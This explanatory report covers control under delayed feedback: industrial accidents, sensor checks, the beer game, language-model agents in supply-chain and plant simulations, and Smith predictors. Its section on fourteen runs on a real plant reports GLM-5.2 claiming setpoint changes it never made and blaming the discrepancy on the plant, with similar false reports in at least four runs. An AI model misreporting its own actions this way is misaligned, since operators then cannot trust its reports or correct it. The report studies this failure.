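On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve should have closed seconds later, but it stuck open. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The Commission also reported that the plant had installed the light after the valve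 stuck open a year earlier, so its owners knew of the danger but chose an indicator that could not detect it.

| Time | Action | Reading | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | The control system signals the valve to close | The light goes out | The valve is stuck open |
| About 4:05 | Operators cut the emergency water supply | The water level looks high | The reactor is losing water |
| 4:11 | Operators do not identify the leak | An alarm shows water in the building's sump | The water has come from the open valve |
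| 5:14 to 5:41 | Operators stop the four coolant pumps | The pumps vibrate severely | The pumps are moving steam as well as water |
| 6:22 | Operators close a backup valve | The pressure starts to rise | The leak has stopped, but the core is partly uncovered |

The water level also misled the operators. They judged how much water the reactor held from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to it. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled and the steam pushed more water into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained to keep the tank from filling completely, so they cut the supply of water that the reactor needed. In the first 100 minutes, water equal to more than a third of the cooling system's capacity escaped.

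The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The light would have stayed off however long the leak lasted.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 52-metre-tall distillation tower. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how they overfilled it while the level reading fell. The level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span, which ended 2.7 metres above the bottom of the tower.

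| Time | Action | Reading | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5:00 a.m. | The night shift stops filling | 99%, or 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 9:51 | The day shift resumes filling with the outlet closed | 97%, or 2.7 m | Above the transmitter's range |
| 11:16 | Operators light two more burners | 93%, or 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | Operators increase the heat | 88%, or 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | Operators reduce the heat and start opening the outlet | 80%, or 2.4 m | 43 m |
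| 1:04 | More liquid is now leaving than entering | 78%, or 2.4 m | 48 m |
| 1:14 | Relief valves open automatically | The pressure jumps | Liquid spills from the top |
| Just before 1:20 | Operators cut the fuel after a radio warning | The radio message reports an overflow | A vapour cloud is spreading, and it explodes |

The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. CSB found that the transmitter's calibration was wrong for this liquid at its operating temperature. Heating made the liquid less dense, which lowered the reading of the already submerged transmitter. The operator at the control board expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the falling reading looked plausible.

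Other instruments failed to correct that impression. A separate high-level alarm was broken, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. A flow meter falsely showed liquid leaving the tower. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been useless for several years. The transmitter's own high-level alarm stayed on throughout, but crews routinely filled the tower past the alarm level during startups.

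The outlet opened too late, and at first this made the overflow worse. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The tower's contents expanded, so the level kept rising even after the total amount had begun to fall.

### Taum Sauk, 2005

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri stores energy by pumping water into a mountaintop reservoir. The reservoir had no spillway, so its safety depended on stopping the pumps in time. Sensors near the bottom measured the pressure of the water above them, and a program converted the pressure into a water level. The sensors hung in pipes that the owner had not anchored to the wall, because bolts would have pierced a new waterproof liner.

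Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, concluded that the pipes had shifted and lifted the sensors, which lowered the readings. The flow from the pumps probably moved the pipes. If so, the pumping was disturbing the sensors that were supposed to limit it. Water flowing out during generation may have helped straighten the pipes again, which would have hidden some of the error.

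Staff had seen warning signs. In September, they saw that the water was higher than the readings showed and added a 12-centimetre correction. In October, they found that the pipes had bowed, lowered the automatic stopping level by about 60 centimetres, and planned a repair for the spring. The *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, adds that the operating staff then checked the level by eye only once a week.

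The table combines the two investigations and measures each level from the lowest point of the reservoir's wall.

| Time | Action | Reading | Estimated true level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December, 5:50 a.m. | The pumps are off after filling | 162 cm below | 34 cm below |
| 13 December, 11:20 to 11:40 p.m. | Two pumps run | Rises 35 cm | Rises about 90 cm |
| 14 December, 4:39 a.m. | The program stops one pump | 164 cm below | About 40 cm below |
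| 14 December, 5:15 a.m. | An operator stops the other pump, just before its automatic limit | 100 cm below | About 20 cm above |
| The next 25 minutes | The pumps remain off | Falls rapidly | The reservoir empties through a breach |

Nobody discovered the error before the wall gave way. The 60-centimetre adjustment was fixed, but the error could still grow, and by the end the error was about 120 centimetres. ENR's *Independent Panel Named to Investigate Missouri Reservoir Failure* reports that the water knocked a house off its foundation and injured three children.

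### What carries over to AI

None of these accidents involved modern AI. Taum Sauk is the closest parallel, because a program there controlled the pumps by comparing a reading with a limit. The program followed its rule correctly, and a more intelligent program with only that reading would also have kept pumping.

But each plant had other readings that contradicted the false one, and an AI might have compared them sooner. An AI also would not have been tired, whereas the board operator at Texas City had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. However, the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range in 15 of the tower's last 19 startups, and an AI trained on those records could easily have learned that this was normal.

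People can also go and look at the equipment, which software in a control room cannot do. The two Taum Sauk employees who noticed the high water in September saw it by climbing onto their vehicle and looking over the wall. Language-model agents are another source of false confirmation because they sometimes report changes they did not make.

These cases show how false confirmation can make a control system fail. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because investigators study the failures that end in disaster.

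### Measuring the result, and choosing where

The most direct remedy is to measure the outcome instead of the command. After Three Mile Island, US regulators called for nuclear plants to show the actual position of relief and safety valves in the control room, according to NRC's *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. A position indicator would have shown the stuck valve immediately, but operators would still have had to notice it. Other lights at Three Mile Island correctly showed that two valves on the emergency water lines were closed, but the operators did not notice those lights for eight minutes. A maintenance tag covered one of them.

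Even an accurate position sensor would not show whether water covers the reactor's core. A measurement nearer to the harm can usually detect more possible errors, but it takes longer to arrive. In the waterworks, the pump's speed is available within seconds but doesn't reveal a weak solution. An analyser beside the pump detects it within about six minutes, while one at the end of the main takes about 36. Moving the only analyser upstream would shorten the lag for dosing errors by about half an hour.

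The price is that the analyser no longer measures what happens to the water afterwards. Chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water and on the pipe wall, so its concentration falls on the way. A simple model is

$$C(t) = C_0\,e^{-kt}$$

where $C_0$ is the starting concentration, $t$ is the travel time and $k$ is the rate of loss. Suppose the dose is 1 milligram per litre and $k$ is normally 0.4 per hour, but growth on the pipe wall raises it to 1.4. The table gives the concentrations in milligrams per litre at four possible positions for the analyser.

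| Position | Travel time | Normal loss | Faster loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the pump | 6 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A quarter of the way | 7.5 min | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Halfway | 15 min | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| End of the main | 30 min | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

If the analyser were beside the pump, it would show a perfect dose even while customers received water with about 40% less chlorine than usual. If it were a quarter of the way along, it could just detect the faster loss, given a detection threshold of 0.1, but it would miss contamination that entered through a crack further along. The waterworks therefore needs to add an analyser near the pump and keep the one at the end.

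### Early signs and calculated readings

A leading indicator is a measurement that usually changes before the outcome does. A meter for organic matter upstream of the pump, for example, could warn the AI that the water is about to consume more chlorine. But an indicator can also change for reasons that don't affect the outcome.

An indicator that is always close to its alarm level loses much of its value as a warning. At Three Mile Island, one emergency procedure gave a temperature of 200 degrees Fahrenheit in the pipe leading from the relief valve as the sign of an open valve. A small leak had kept the pipe near that temperature before the accident. When the recorded temperature reached 285 degrees, the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening.

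A soft sensor is a calculation that estimates a quantity from other measurements that are faster or more reliable. The operators at Texas City could have used one of the simplest, a material balance, which adds up what enters a vessel and subtracts what leaves. If $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows and $S$ is the tower's cross-sectional area, the level $L$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}}{S}$$

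About 20,000 barrels a day were entering a tower 3.8 metres wide, and almost nothing was leaving, so the level would have risen by roughly 11.6 metres an hour. Starting from 4 metres at 9:51, it would have reached just over 20 metres by 11:16, which agrees with the CSB's reconstruction.

The operators did not know the true starting level or that the outflow reading was false. But from the starting level they believed, 2.7 metres, and the metered outflow of 4,100 barrels a day, they could still have estimated a level of about 16 metres, when the transmitter showed 2.6 metres. This rough calculation from partly wrong data would have revealed the problem two hours before the overflow.

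The control system did not make this calculation and displayed the inflow and outflow on separate screens. CSB notes that after a 1994 refinery explosion at Milford Haven, British regulators had recommended material-balance displays where appropriate.

A material balance becomes less reliable over time because it accumulates every error in the flow measurements. At Texas City, an error of 1% in the inflow would shift the estimated level by nearly 3 metres in a day. The calculation also ignores the liquid's expansion when heated. It gives a level of about 37 metres at 12:42, when the liquid had reached 43. More elaborate soft sensors can include such effects, but a model fitted to normal operation may be wrong during a startup. An operator still needs occasional direct measurements to correct the estimate.

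### Independent checks and expiry times

Taum Sauk's control program recorded how fast the water level was rising, but it lacked what FERC calls "boundary checking", an alarm for implausible rates. Late on 13 December, two pumps ran for 20 minutes and the reading rose by little more than a third of the expected amount. An alarm for any rise below half the expected rate would have sounded more than five hours before the breach, though waves and turbulence would also have caused some false alarms.

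This check compares rates, so it can detect a sensor that is moving but not one that moved last week. A pressure gauge in the power station could have revealed the older error. On the morning before the breach, with the pumps off, it showed a level 128 centimetres higher than the reservoir's sensors. But the gauge was accurate only in still water, and the gap between its readings and the sensors' varied with the season, so a useful alarm would have needed different limits in summer and winter.

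The remaining sensors at Taum Sauk could not check each other because they hung in the same pipe. When the pipe moved, both readings fell, and averaging them could not remove the error.

The reservoir also had two backup probes that could stop the pumps when water touched them. Someone had raised both above the lowest part of the wall, so water would spill over before reaching either one. To prevent false alarms, staff had also changed the program so that both probes had to stay wet for 60 seconds before the pumps would stop. Suppose each probe has a 10% chance of failing when needed, and that the failures are independent. Protection then fails 1% of the time if either probe can stop the pumps, but 19% of the time if both must respond.

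Timestamps address a different problem, in which an old reading looks current. If the link to the chlorine analyser breaks, the control system may keep showing the last value. The waterworks can attach the sampling time to each reading and make the reading expire after, say, six minutes. The AI then has to treat the chlorine level as unknown instead of unchanged.

The sampling time also lets the AI match a reading to the right dose. Water sampled at the end of the main at 12:40 passed the pump at 12:10 if the flow was 120 cubic metres an hour, or at 11:50 if it was the night-time flow of 72. But an expiry time cannot detect a sensor that keeps sending new but wrong values, as happened at Texas City and Taum Sauk.

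### Small actions that produce evidence

An AI can also make a small change to test its instruments. Su proposes that an agent vary one factor at a time, compare the results at different settings, and observe for longer or over a wider area if nothing changes. If the response repeatedly follows the test, it is less likely to be a coincidence.

Suppose the chlorine analyser has shown exactly the same reading for an hour. The AI raises the dose by 0.2 milligrams per litre from noon to 12:20, which adds only 8 grams of chlorine. After the normal chlorine loss in the main, a working analyser should show a rise of about 0.16 milligrams per litre between roughly 12:30 and 12:55. If the reading stays flat, there is a fault, but the test alone can't establish whether it is in the analyser, the pump or the water.

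Like a small trial, a test action must be large enough to detect but small enough to be harmless, and its result must arrive within the process safety time.

Stopping an action can also be a test. At Taum Sauk, a pause in pumping would have let the water settle and made the power station's gauge usable. When FERC's staff compared the instruments, they left out readings from the first 15 minutes after a shutdown, so a pause of about that length before the final stage of filling would probably have exposed the error.

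## How people and language-model agents act when feedback is late

A controller can use late readings safely only if it tracks which of its own actions the readings do not yet reflect. People are bad at this, even when they have a written record of those actions. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language-model agents do better, mostly in simulations. The main exception is a test at the Korean air-drying plant, where the most serious failure had little to do with delay.

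### People in the beer game

The standard experiment on human control under delay is the beer game, a board game from MIT in which four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below and decides how much to order from the supplier above. An order takes about four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, each case on backorder costs $1.00 a week, and the team tries to minimise the total. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

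Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, published in *Management Science* in 1989) analysed 11 games in which 44 players, from undergraduates to senior executives, ran a simulated beer supply chain. The only disturbance was a lasting rise in customer demand, from four cases a week to eight, in week 5. Orders still rose and fell in a cycle of about 21 weeks, and the swings grew from the retailer to the factory, whose orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Players typically ran out of beer, ordered heavily, and then had far too much.

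The average team's costs were ten times the benchmark. The system was too complex for Sterman to calculate the lowest possible cost, which might have been even lower than the benchmark, so he used the best result from a simple ordering rule that relied only on information available to the players.

The same rule, with different constants, describes what the players did:

$$O = \hat{D} + \alpha\,(S' - S - \beta P)$$

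Here $O$ is the order, which cannot be negative, $\hat{D}$ is the demand the player expects, $S$ is the stock minus any backlog, $P$ is the quantity ordered but not yet received, and $S'$ is a target. $\alpha$ is the correction gain, and $\beta$ is the fraction of pending orders the player counts. The best value for both constants was 1, because a player who counts every pending order can safely close the whole gap at once. The players averaged 0.26 for $\alpha$, which means they corrected cautiously, but they averaged 0.34 for $\beta$, which means they counted only about a third of what they had on order.

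Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who forgets the meal already ordered and orders another each time the waiter passes. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once. Sterman suggests this belief makes it harder for players to learn from the game, because they look for the cause in the wrong place.

In the waterworks illustration, the AI that corrected the dose every 10 minutes ignored its pending corrections, so its $\beta$ was zero. If it counts a fraction $\beta$ of them, the error in the dose follows

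$$x(t+1) = x(t) - b\,\big[(1-\beta)\,x(t-d) + \beta\,x(t)\big]$$

With a gain $b$ of 0.6 and a delay $d$ of three steps, the swings grow when $\beta$ is zero. With the players' $\beta$ of 0.34, each swing is about 70% as large as the last. The dose still overshoots badly and is 0.76 milligrams per litre too low at 13:20, compared with 1.64 when $\beta$ is zero. Even partial attention to pending actions can therefore make an unstable loop stable.

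### Language models in the same game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles in a simulated beer game to language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Without any special help, Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower than the students' and GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower, while older models had roughly double the students' costs.

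Individual runs differed widely from these averages. Long and colleagues ran each model 30 times with identical customer demand. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run. Qwen-3 4B's cost averaged 1,585 and reached 2,847. In Qwen's games, the retailer's orders hardly varied between runs, but the factory's varied widely, and the variation grew over time. A small random difference in an early order changes the stock and the pending orders, which affect every later decision.

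Long and colleagues asked the model for 10 or 100 answers per order and used the most common one, but the runs differed as much as before. This suggests that random variation in single answers was not the whole problem. They concluded that the models had no stable ordering policy. The models overreacted to backlogs and neglected beer that was already on its way. Extra data on pending orders helped little and often made the swings worse.

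Newer models count more of their pending orders than Sterman's players did, with one exception. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested two models each from OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated supply chain with a four-day delivery time, and estimated how much each pending unit reduced the next order. The table shows this estimate for each model alongside its costs in normal weather, relative to those of a textbook rule that orders enough to bring stock plus pending orders up to a fixed total.

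| Who places the orders | Share of pending orders counted | Cost above the textbook rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69% to 90% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47% to 80% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% to 84% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% at most | 77% |
| A rule with the average constants of Sterman's players | 34% | 116% |

The ranges cover the four roles in the chain. In two of those roles, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered more when more stock was already on its way. Neglect of pending orders does not explain all the extra cost. Claude Opus 5.5 counted about as much of its pending orders as GPT-6.2 Sol did but ran up considerably higher costs, mainly because it held more stock.

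The researchers then warned the agents that a typhoon might close the port. The first warning came on day 11 and the closure, if it happened, on day 17, so only orders placed by day 12 could arrive in time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 placed only 27% of its extra orders on days 11 and 12. From the closure announcement until the port reopened, it ordered about 31 units more than it did in the same closure without a warning, although none of these could arrive before then. For both Claude models, the warning raised costs in all ten demand sequences tested. For the two GPT models, the average increase was small enough to be due to chance.

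The prompt listed stock and pending orders separately. Joo and colleagues propose showing the agents their sum instead, which would test whether failure to count pending orders causes the losses. They ran every model at low reasoning effort with one version of the prompt, so the ranking may not hold under other settings.

Unpredictable demand alone does not explain the swings. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) simulated supply chains with known, steady demand, and the swings still grew from the retailer to the factory with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They describe the agents as much steadier than people, which is true on average. The mean variance of orders was between 29 and 58 for the agents, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 in two human studies. But the median variance was 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for the people. A typical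 agent was only somewhat steadier than a typical person, and a few people who ordered wildly account for most of the difference in the means.

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, found a different weakness in three small models, which ordered in bursts when they ran a simulated supply chain with a three-period delivery delay. Customers bought about 12 units each period, but GPT-6 Luna, as the retailer, typically ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. The models' stated reasons mentioned incoming shipments, so they don't seem to have overlooked their pending orders.

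Amar's reruns also show that small experiments can mislead. In two GPT-6 Luna games with identical customer demand, the variance of orders at the top of the chain was 8 times that of demand in the first game and 134 times in the second. Amar had played only three games per condition, which is too few to show how a given model responds to a disruption.

### Estimating how long to wait

An agent that knows how long an action takes can avoid acting again too soon. She and colleagues, whose agents chose when to check on commands to a simulated server cluster, tested whether language models can learn this. Three types of command took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. Each model had 12 attempts, and before each new one it received a summary of how many checks it had made last time and how long it had taken. The researchers scored each attempt as

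$$N\,\exp\left(\frac{T_{\text{confirm}} - T_{\text{true}}}{T_{\text{true}}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of checks, $T_{\text{true}}$ is the time the command took and $T_{\text{confirm}}$ is the time at which the agent found out that it had finished. A perfect score is 1, and higher scores are worse.

Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 began with long waits and shortened them with experience. The prompt had recommended this strategy, so the result shows they could carry it out, but not that they would have thought of it on their own. GPT-5.1 estimated the times well from the start.

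Qwen3-next-80B waited 60 seconds every time, and its scores were competitive. The scoring can favor a single late check over two well-timed ones. For a command that takes 35 seconds, a 60-second wait scores $e^{25/35}$, or about 2.0. An agent that checked at 30 seconds and again at 40 would score $2e^{5/35}$, or about 2.3, which is worse, even though it would find out 20 seconds sooner that the command had finished.

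A fixed wait worked because 60 seconds was long enough for all three types of command. It would be less reliable in the waterworks, where water takes 30 minutes to reach the analyser by day and 50 at night. An AI that always waited 40 minutes would see the result of its action by day, but at night it would act again 10 minutes before the affected water arrived.

### Choosing constants for a process with dead time

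*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can choose suitable constants for PID controllers. The 200 simulated processes had dead times of 1 to 200 seconds. Half had one time constant and half had two, and each started with a badly tuned controller. The model proposed new constants, a simulator calculated the response, and the model could use a description of that response to try again, up to eight attempts in all. A controller passed if the process settled, overshot its target by less than 15% and ended within 1% of it.

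| Model | Passed at the first attempt | Passed within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained for this task | 94% | 95% |

The untrained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, proposed the same constants in every later attempt whenever its first attempt failed. Of its 31 successes, 25 used constants copied exactly from examples in the prompt. Training on simulated processes made the model more reliable than either of the large models, so size was not the main obstacle.

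The examples in the prompt also affected how strongly a model corrected errors. One process had a dead time of 84 seconds and a time constant of 204 seconds, and its original controller overshot by 44.58%. When the prompt contained examples of balanced tuning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reduced the overshoot to 5.56% on its first attempt. With examples of aggressive tuning, it raised the proportional constant from 0.845 to 3.6, and the process still overshot by 45.78% after eight attempts. The aggressive controller also had a slightly larger total error over time than the balanced one.

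These models always received a description of the complete response before they tried again. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model understands how dead time affects a process, but not whether it can wait for delayed evidence before acting. Shou and colleagues also left out sensor noise and actuator limits, and they advise engineers to check any recommended constants before using them in a plant.

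Shou and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Roberts and colleagues (2026) in which a language model failed to regulate a water tank when it operated the tank directly. When the model instead adjusted the constants of a PID controller, the tank responded better under normal conditions, but the model made erratic changes when the measurements drifted steadily. Shou and colleagues do not report which model Wen's team used, how long the tank's delay was or why direct control failed, so their account is not evidence that delay caused the failure. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, found that language models given only a prompt could produce viable control actions, so direct control does not always fail.

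### Fourteen runs on a real plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, agents changed setpoints on working industrial equipment. In eight runs, an agent had to make the very dry air leaving a test chamber slightly less dry by raising its dew point. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, did some of these runs and gpt-5.6-sol did the others. All eight reached the target band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. In the six temperature runs mentioned earlier, GLM-5.2 had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. Two of these runs failed, but the chamber was still unusually warm after daytime experiments when they started, so they do not show whether the agent could have reached the target.

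The chamber had a time constant of about three hours and software prompted the agent every ten minutes, so the agent had little evidence at each decision. Raising the supply-air setpoint by one degree eventually warmed the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2 degrees, but only about 5% of that change appeared within ten minutes. To see the effect by the next prompt, the agent would have had to detect a rise of about a hundredth of a degree.

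The task was forgiving, however. The target band was 0.3 to 0.9 degrees above the starting temperature, and moving the setpoint across its whole permitted range could raise the chamber by only about 1 degree. The successful runs show that the agent could move a slow process in the right direction, but they hardly tested whether it would overshoot.

The agents sent 61 commands to the plant's safety layer, which refused 25 of them. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint that the agent was not allowed to change in that run. The researchers had told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could use, so the agents could find out only by trying. In 11 of the 15 cases, they chose the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint. Most of these 15 refusals therefore reflect the design of the test more than bad judgement.

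Nine other commands exceeded the limit on cumulative change, and one was too large a step. In one temperature run, the agent kept commanding further changes after it had reached the cumulative limit, and five refusals in a row ended the run. Most of the effect of its earlier changes was probably still to come, so this may be the same mistake that Sterman's players made. But the agent may also have correctly calculated that the permitted change was too small to reach the target.

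In another temperature run, GLM-5.2 issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it reported five setpoint changes and gave read-back values for four of them. Twice it read the real setpoint, which had not changed, and both times it attributed the discrepancy to the plant.

Sterman's players also blamed outside causes, but they had placed real orders and misunderstood the delayed effects. GLM-5.2 had taken no action that could have a delayed effect, and reading the setpoint was enough to show this. The slow chamber made the false reports harder to notice, because someone who watched only the temperature would have expected almost no change in the first ten minutes, whether or not the agent had acted. After 3 hours and 10 minutes, a real change would have produced about 65% of its effect.

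In at least four of the 14 runs, agents reported changes they had not made. The researchers also had two models, gpt-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, check each factual statement against the information the agent had at that point. In GLM-5.2's runs, 24% to 68% of the statements lacked support, compared with 4% to 19% for gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data every time it responded. Although gpt-5.6-sol was judging some of its own statements, Claude Opus 5.5 found similar shares in each run.

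GLM-5.2 made many of its unsupported statements in responses where it had not used a tool. In two runs, the software put current readings into every prompt and prompted the agent again when it answered without a tool call. The unsupported share in those runs was 31% to 38%, compared with 47% to 59% in otherwise similar runs. The two runs were also shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

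### Which failures come from the delay

To tell whether delay causes a failure, we can ask whether the failure would remain if every result arrived immediately. Forgetting pending orders would not, because no orders would be pending. False reports of setpoint changes would remain, and Qwen3-0.6B would still repeat constants that had just failed.

Poor knowledge of the plant causes errors even when feedback is not delayed. *Narrow and Deep* also tested four open-weight models on nine tasks replayed from the plant's records, so the models never had to wait for a result. In one task, the drying unit's own automatic control had stopped it twice outside its schedule, and the tempting mistake was to diagnose a fault. Giving the models a written description of the plant's sensors, connections and known problems raised the share of trials in which they avoided a task's most tempting mistake from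 60.5% to 80.2%.

Agents can fail to benefit from good information because they don't look it up. When the researchers put the plant's documents behind a search tool instead of in the prompt, the models used the tool in only 21 of 108 trials and scored lower. GLM-5.2 used a different tool, for looking up facts about the plant, in all 27 of its trials, while EXAONE-4.5-33B used it in two. But GLM-5.2 often reported on the live plant without checking its state, so an agent may use tools reliably in one task and neglect them in another.

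Software faults can look like bad decisions. In Amar's first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 calls failed, mostly because its answers exceeded a length limit. The simulation recorded each failure as a decision to order nothing, which made the model's ordering look more erratic than it was. In a plant, a missing answer could likewise be mistaken for a decision to leave the setpoint alone, and with a long verification lag, the mistake might not show up in the readings for hours.

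## Predicting the effects of actions still in progress

A controller can compensate for late readings by recording its pending actions and using a model of the process to predict their effects. It then acts on its estimate of the current state instead of the last reading, and that estimate is only as good as the model. The best ordering rule in the beer game did this by counting every pending order, and automated insulin pumps do it by tracking "insulin on board", the insulin that is still working. Engineers have used the idea since the 1950s, and recent AI systems use it in several forms.

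### The Smith predictor

The engineer Otto Smith published the best-known version in 1957. *Control of dead-time process*, a review, describes the Smith predictor as the most widely used way to compensate for dead time in loops with one action and one measurement. At each decision, the controller does four things:

1. It uses the model to calculate what the result of its actions would be now if the process had no dead time, $y_p(t)$.
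2. It looks up the same calculation from one dead time ago, $y_p(t-D)$, which is the reading it should be getting now.
3. It subtracts this expected reading from the actual reading, $y(t)$. Any gap comes from a disturbance or an error in the model.
4. It adds the gap to the calculation from step 1 and compares the total with the setpoint.

The predicted present value is therefore

$$\hat{y}(t) = y_p(t) + \big[\,y(t) - y_p(t-D)\,\big]$$

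*Control of Processes with Long Dead Time*, a worked example from the engineering-software company MathWorks, simulates a process with a dead time of 93.9 seconds and a time constant of 40.2 seconds. A proportional-integral (PI) controller took about 600 seconds to settle, and raising its gain soon made it unstable. With a Smith predictor, the proportional gain could be 11 times larger, and the process responded much faster without overshooting.

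MathWorks then changed the simulated process by 4% to 11% without updating the model, and both controllers were sensitive to the mismatch. Filtering the difference between predicted and measured output more heavily made the predictor more consistent but slightly slower. In theory, one filter would cancel disturbances perfectly even with a wrong model, but it would need future readings.

Smith's original design also works only for processes that settle by themselves, because in an unstable process, a small difference between the model and reality keeps growing.

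### The chlorine dose with a correct model

In the waterworks example without the tank, a 30-minute journey and a few minutes of analysis delay feedback by three steps. Suppose the amount of organic matter in the source water falls at noon, so the water needs 1 milligram per litre less chlorine. The unchanged dose is now 1 milligram per litre too high, and the AI cannot find the cause in its own records.

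To predict the present error, the AI takes the error in the latest reading and adds every change it has made to the dose since that water passed the pump. At 12:40 the reading shows an excess of 1 and no changes are pending, so the prediction is also 1. With a correction gain of 0.6, the AI lowers the dose by 0.6. The 12:50 reading still shows an excess of 1, but the AI subtracts its pending cut and gets 0.4. It lowers the dose by another 0.24, which leaves an excess of 0.16.

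Without prediction, a gain of 0.6 made the swings grow. With a correct model, the error follows

$$x(t+1) = (1-b)\,x(t)$$

which is the equation for a loop with no delay. The largest stable gain rises from 0.445 to 2, and a gain of 1 removes the whole error at 12:40.

Prediction accounts for the AI's own actions, but it does not shorten the first 40 minutes, because the AI can't detect the change in the water until it appears in a reading.

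### The same model with the wrong delay

Now suppose the flow has fallen to 72 cubic metres an hour, so the water takes 50 minutes to reach the analyser, but the model still uses a 30-minute delay. The table shows the dose error, in milligrams per litre, after the same noon disturbance.

| Time | Correct model, gain 1 | Wrong delay, gain 1 | Wrong delay, gain 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
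| 12:40 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 13:00 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 13:20 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 13:40 | 0 | −1 | 0.08 |
| 14:00 | 0 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 14:20 | 0 | −1 | −0.22 |
| 14:40 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 15:00 | 0 | −1 | −0.16 |
| 15:20 | 0 | 2 | −0.10 |
| 15:40 | 0 | −2 | −0.01 |
| 16:00 | 0 | 3 | 0.03 |

With a gain of 1, the AI correctly removes the whole excess at 13:00. The 13:40 reading measures water that passed the pump at 12:40, before the cut, so it still shows an excess of 1. But the model matches that reading with the reduced 13:00 dose, so the AI concludes that a new disturbance has added another 1 and cuts the dose again. The effects of this needless cut appear 20 minutes later than the model predicts, which causes more wrong corrections.

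The next table gives the largest stable gain for different travel times.

| True travel time | Without prediction | With a model that assumes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 0.445 | 2 |
| 40 min | 0.347 | 0.67 |
| 50 min | 0.285 | 0.53 |

At any given gain, this faulty prediction still leaves a wider stability margin than no prediction. The danger is that an engineer who trusts the model will choose a gain near 1. Overestimating the delay is no safer. If the model assumes a delay of 50 minutes and the water takes 30, the gain limit is about 0.51.

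The waterworks could avoid this error by using a flow meter to match each reading to the right dose. In general, though, a wrong delay estimate can have strange effects. In *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, Grimholt and Skogestad tuned a predictor for a process whose dead time and time constant were both 1. It became unstable if the true dead time was between 0.34 and 0.55, between 1.48 and 1.85, or above 2.38. An engineer who tested it with a dead time of 2 would find it stable and could easily assume, wrongly, that it was also stable at 1.6.

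Grimholt and Skogestad also dispute that the Smith predictor performs much better than PID control. At equal robustness, it reduced the error by only 2% to 11% for a process that was all dead time, and a full PID controller did better for the three other processes they tested. MathWorks found a larger advantage because it compared a fast predictor with a cautious controller that had no derivative term. Grimholt and Skogestad recommend using a well-tuned PID controller instead of the Smith predictor. Their case is strong for simple loops, but it does not cover processes with many interacting actions and limits.

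### Model predictive control

Model predictive control uses the model to choose the next action as well as to estimate the present state. The conference presentation *PID control of dead-time processes* lists it as the advanced solution to dead time, after PID and the Smith predictor. The controller starts from the estimated state, including pending actions, and calculates the results of many sequences of future actions. It rejects sequences that break a limit, such as a maximum dose, and scores the others by how closely they keep to the setpoint. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the calculation when the next reading arrives.

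The calculation has to cover a period longer than the dead time. If the AI in the waterworks looked only 20 minutes ahead, it would predict the same readings for every dose, because all the water that will reach the analyser in that time is already in the main.

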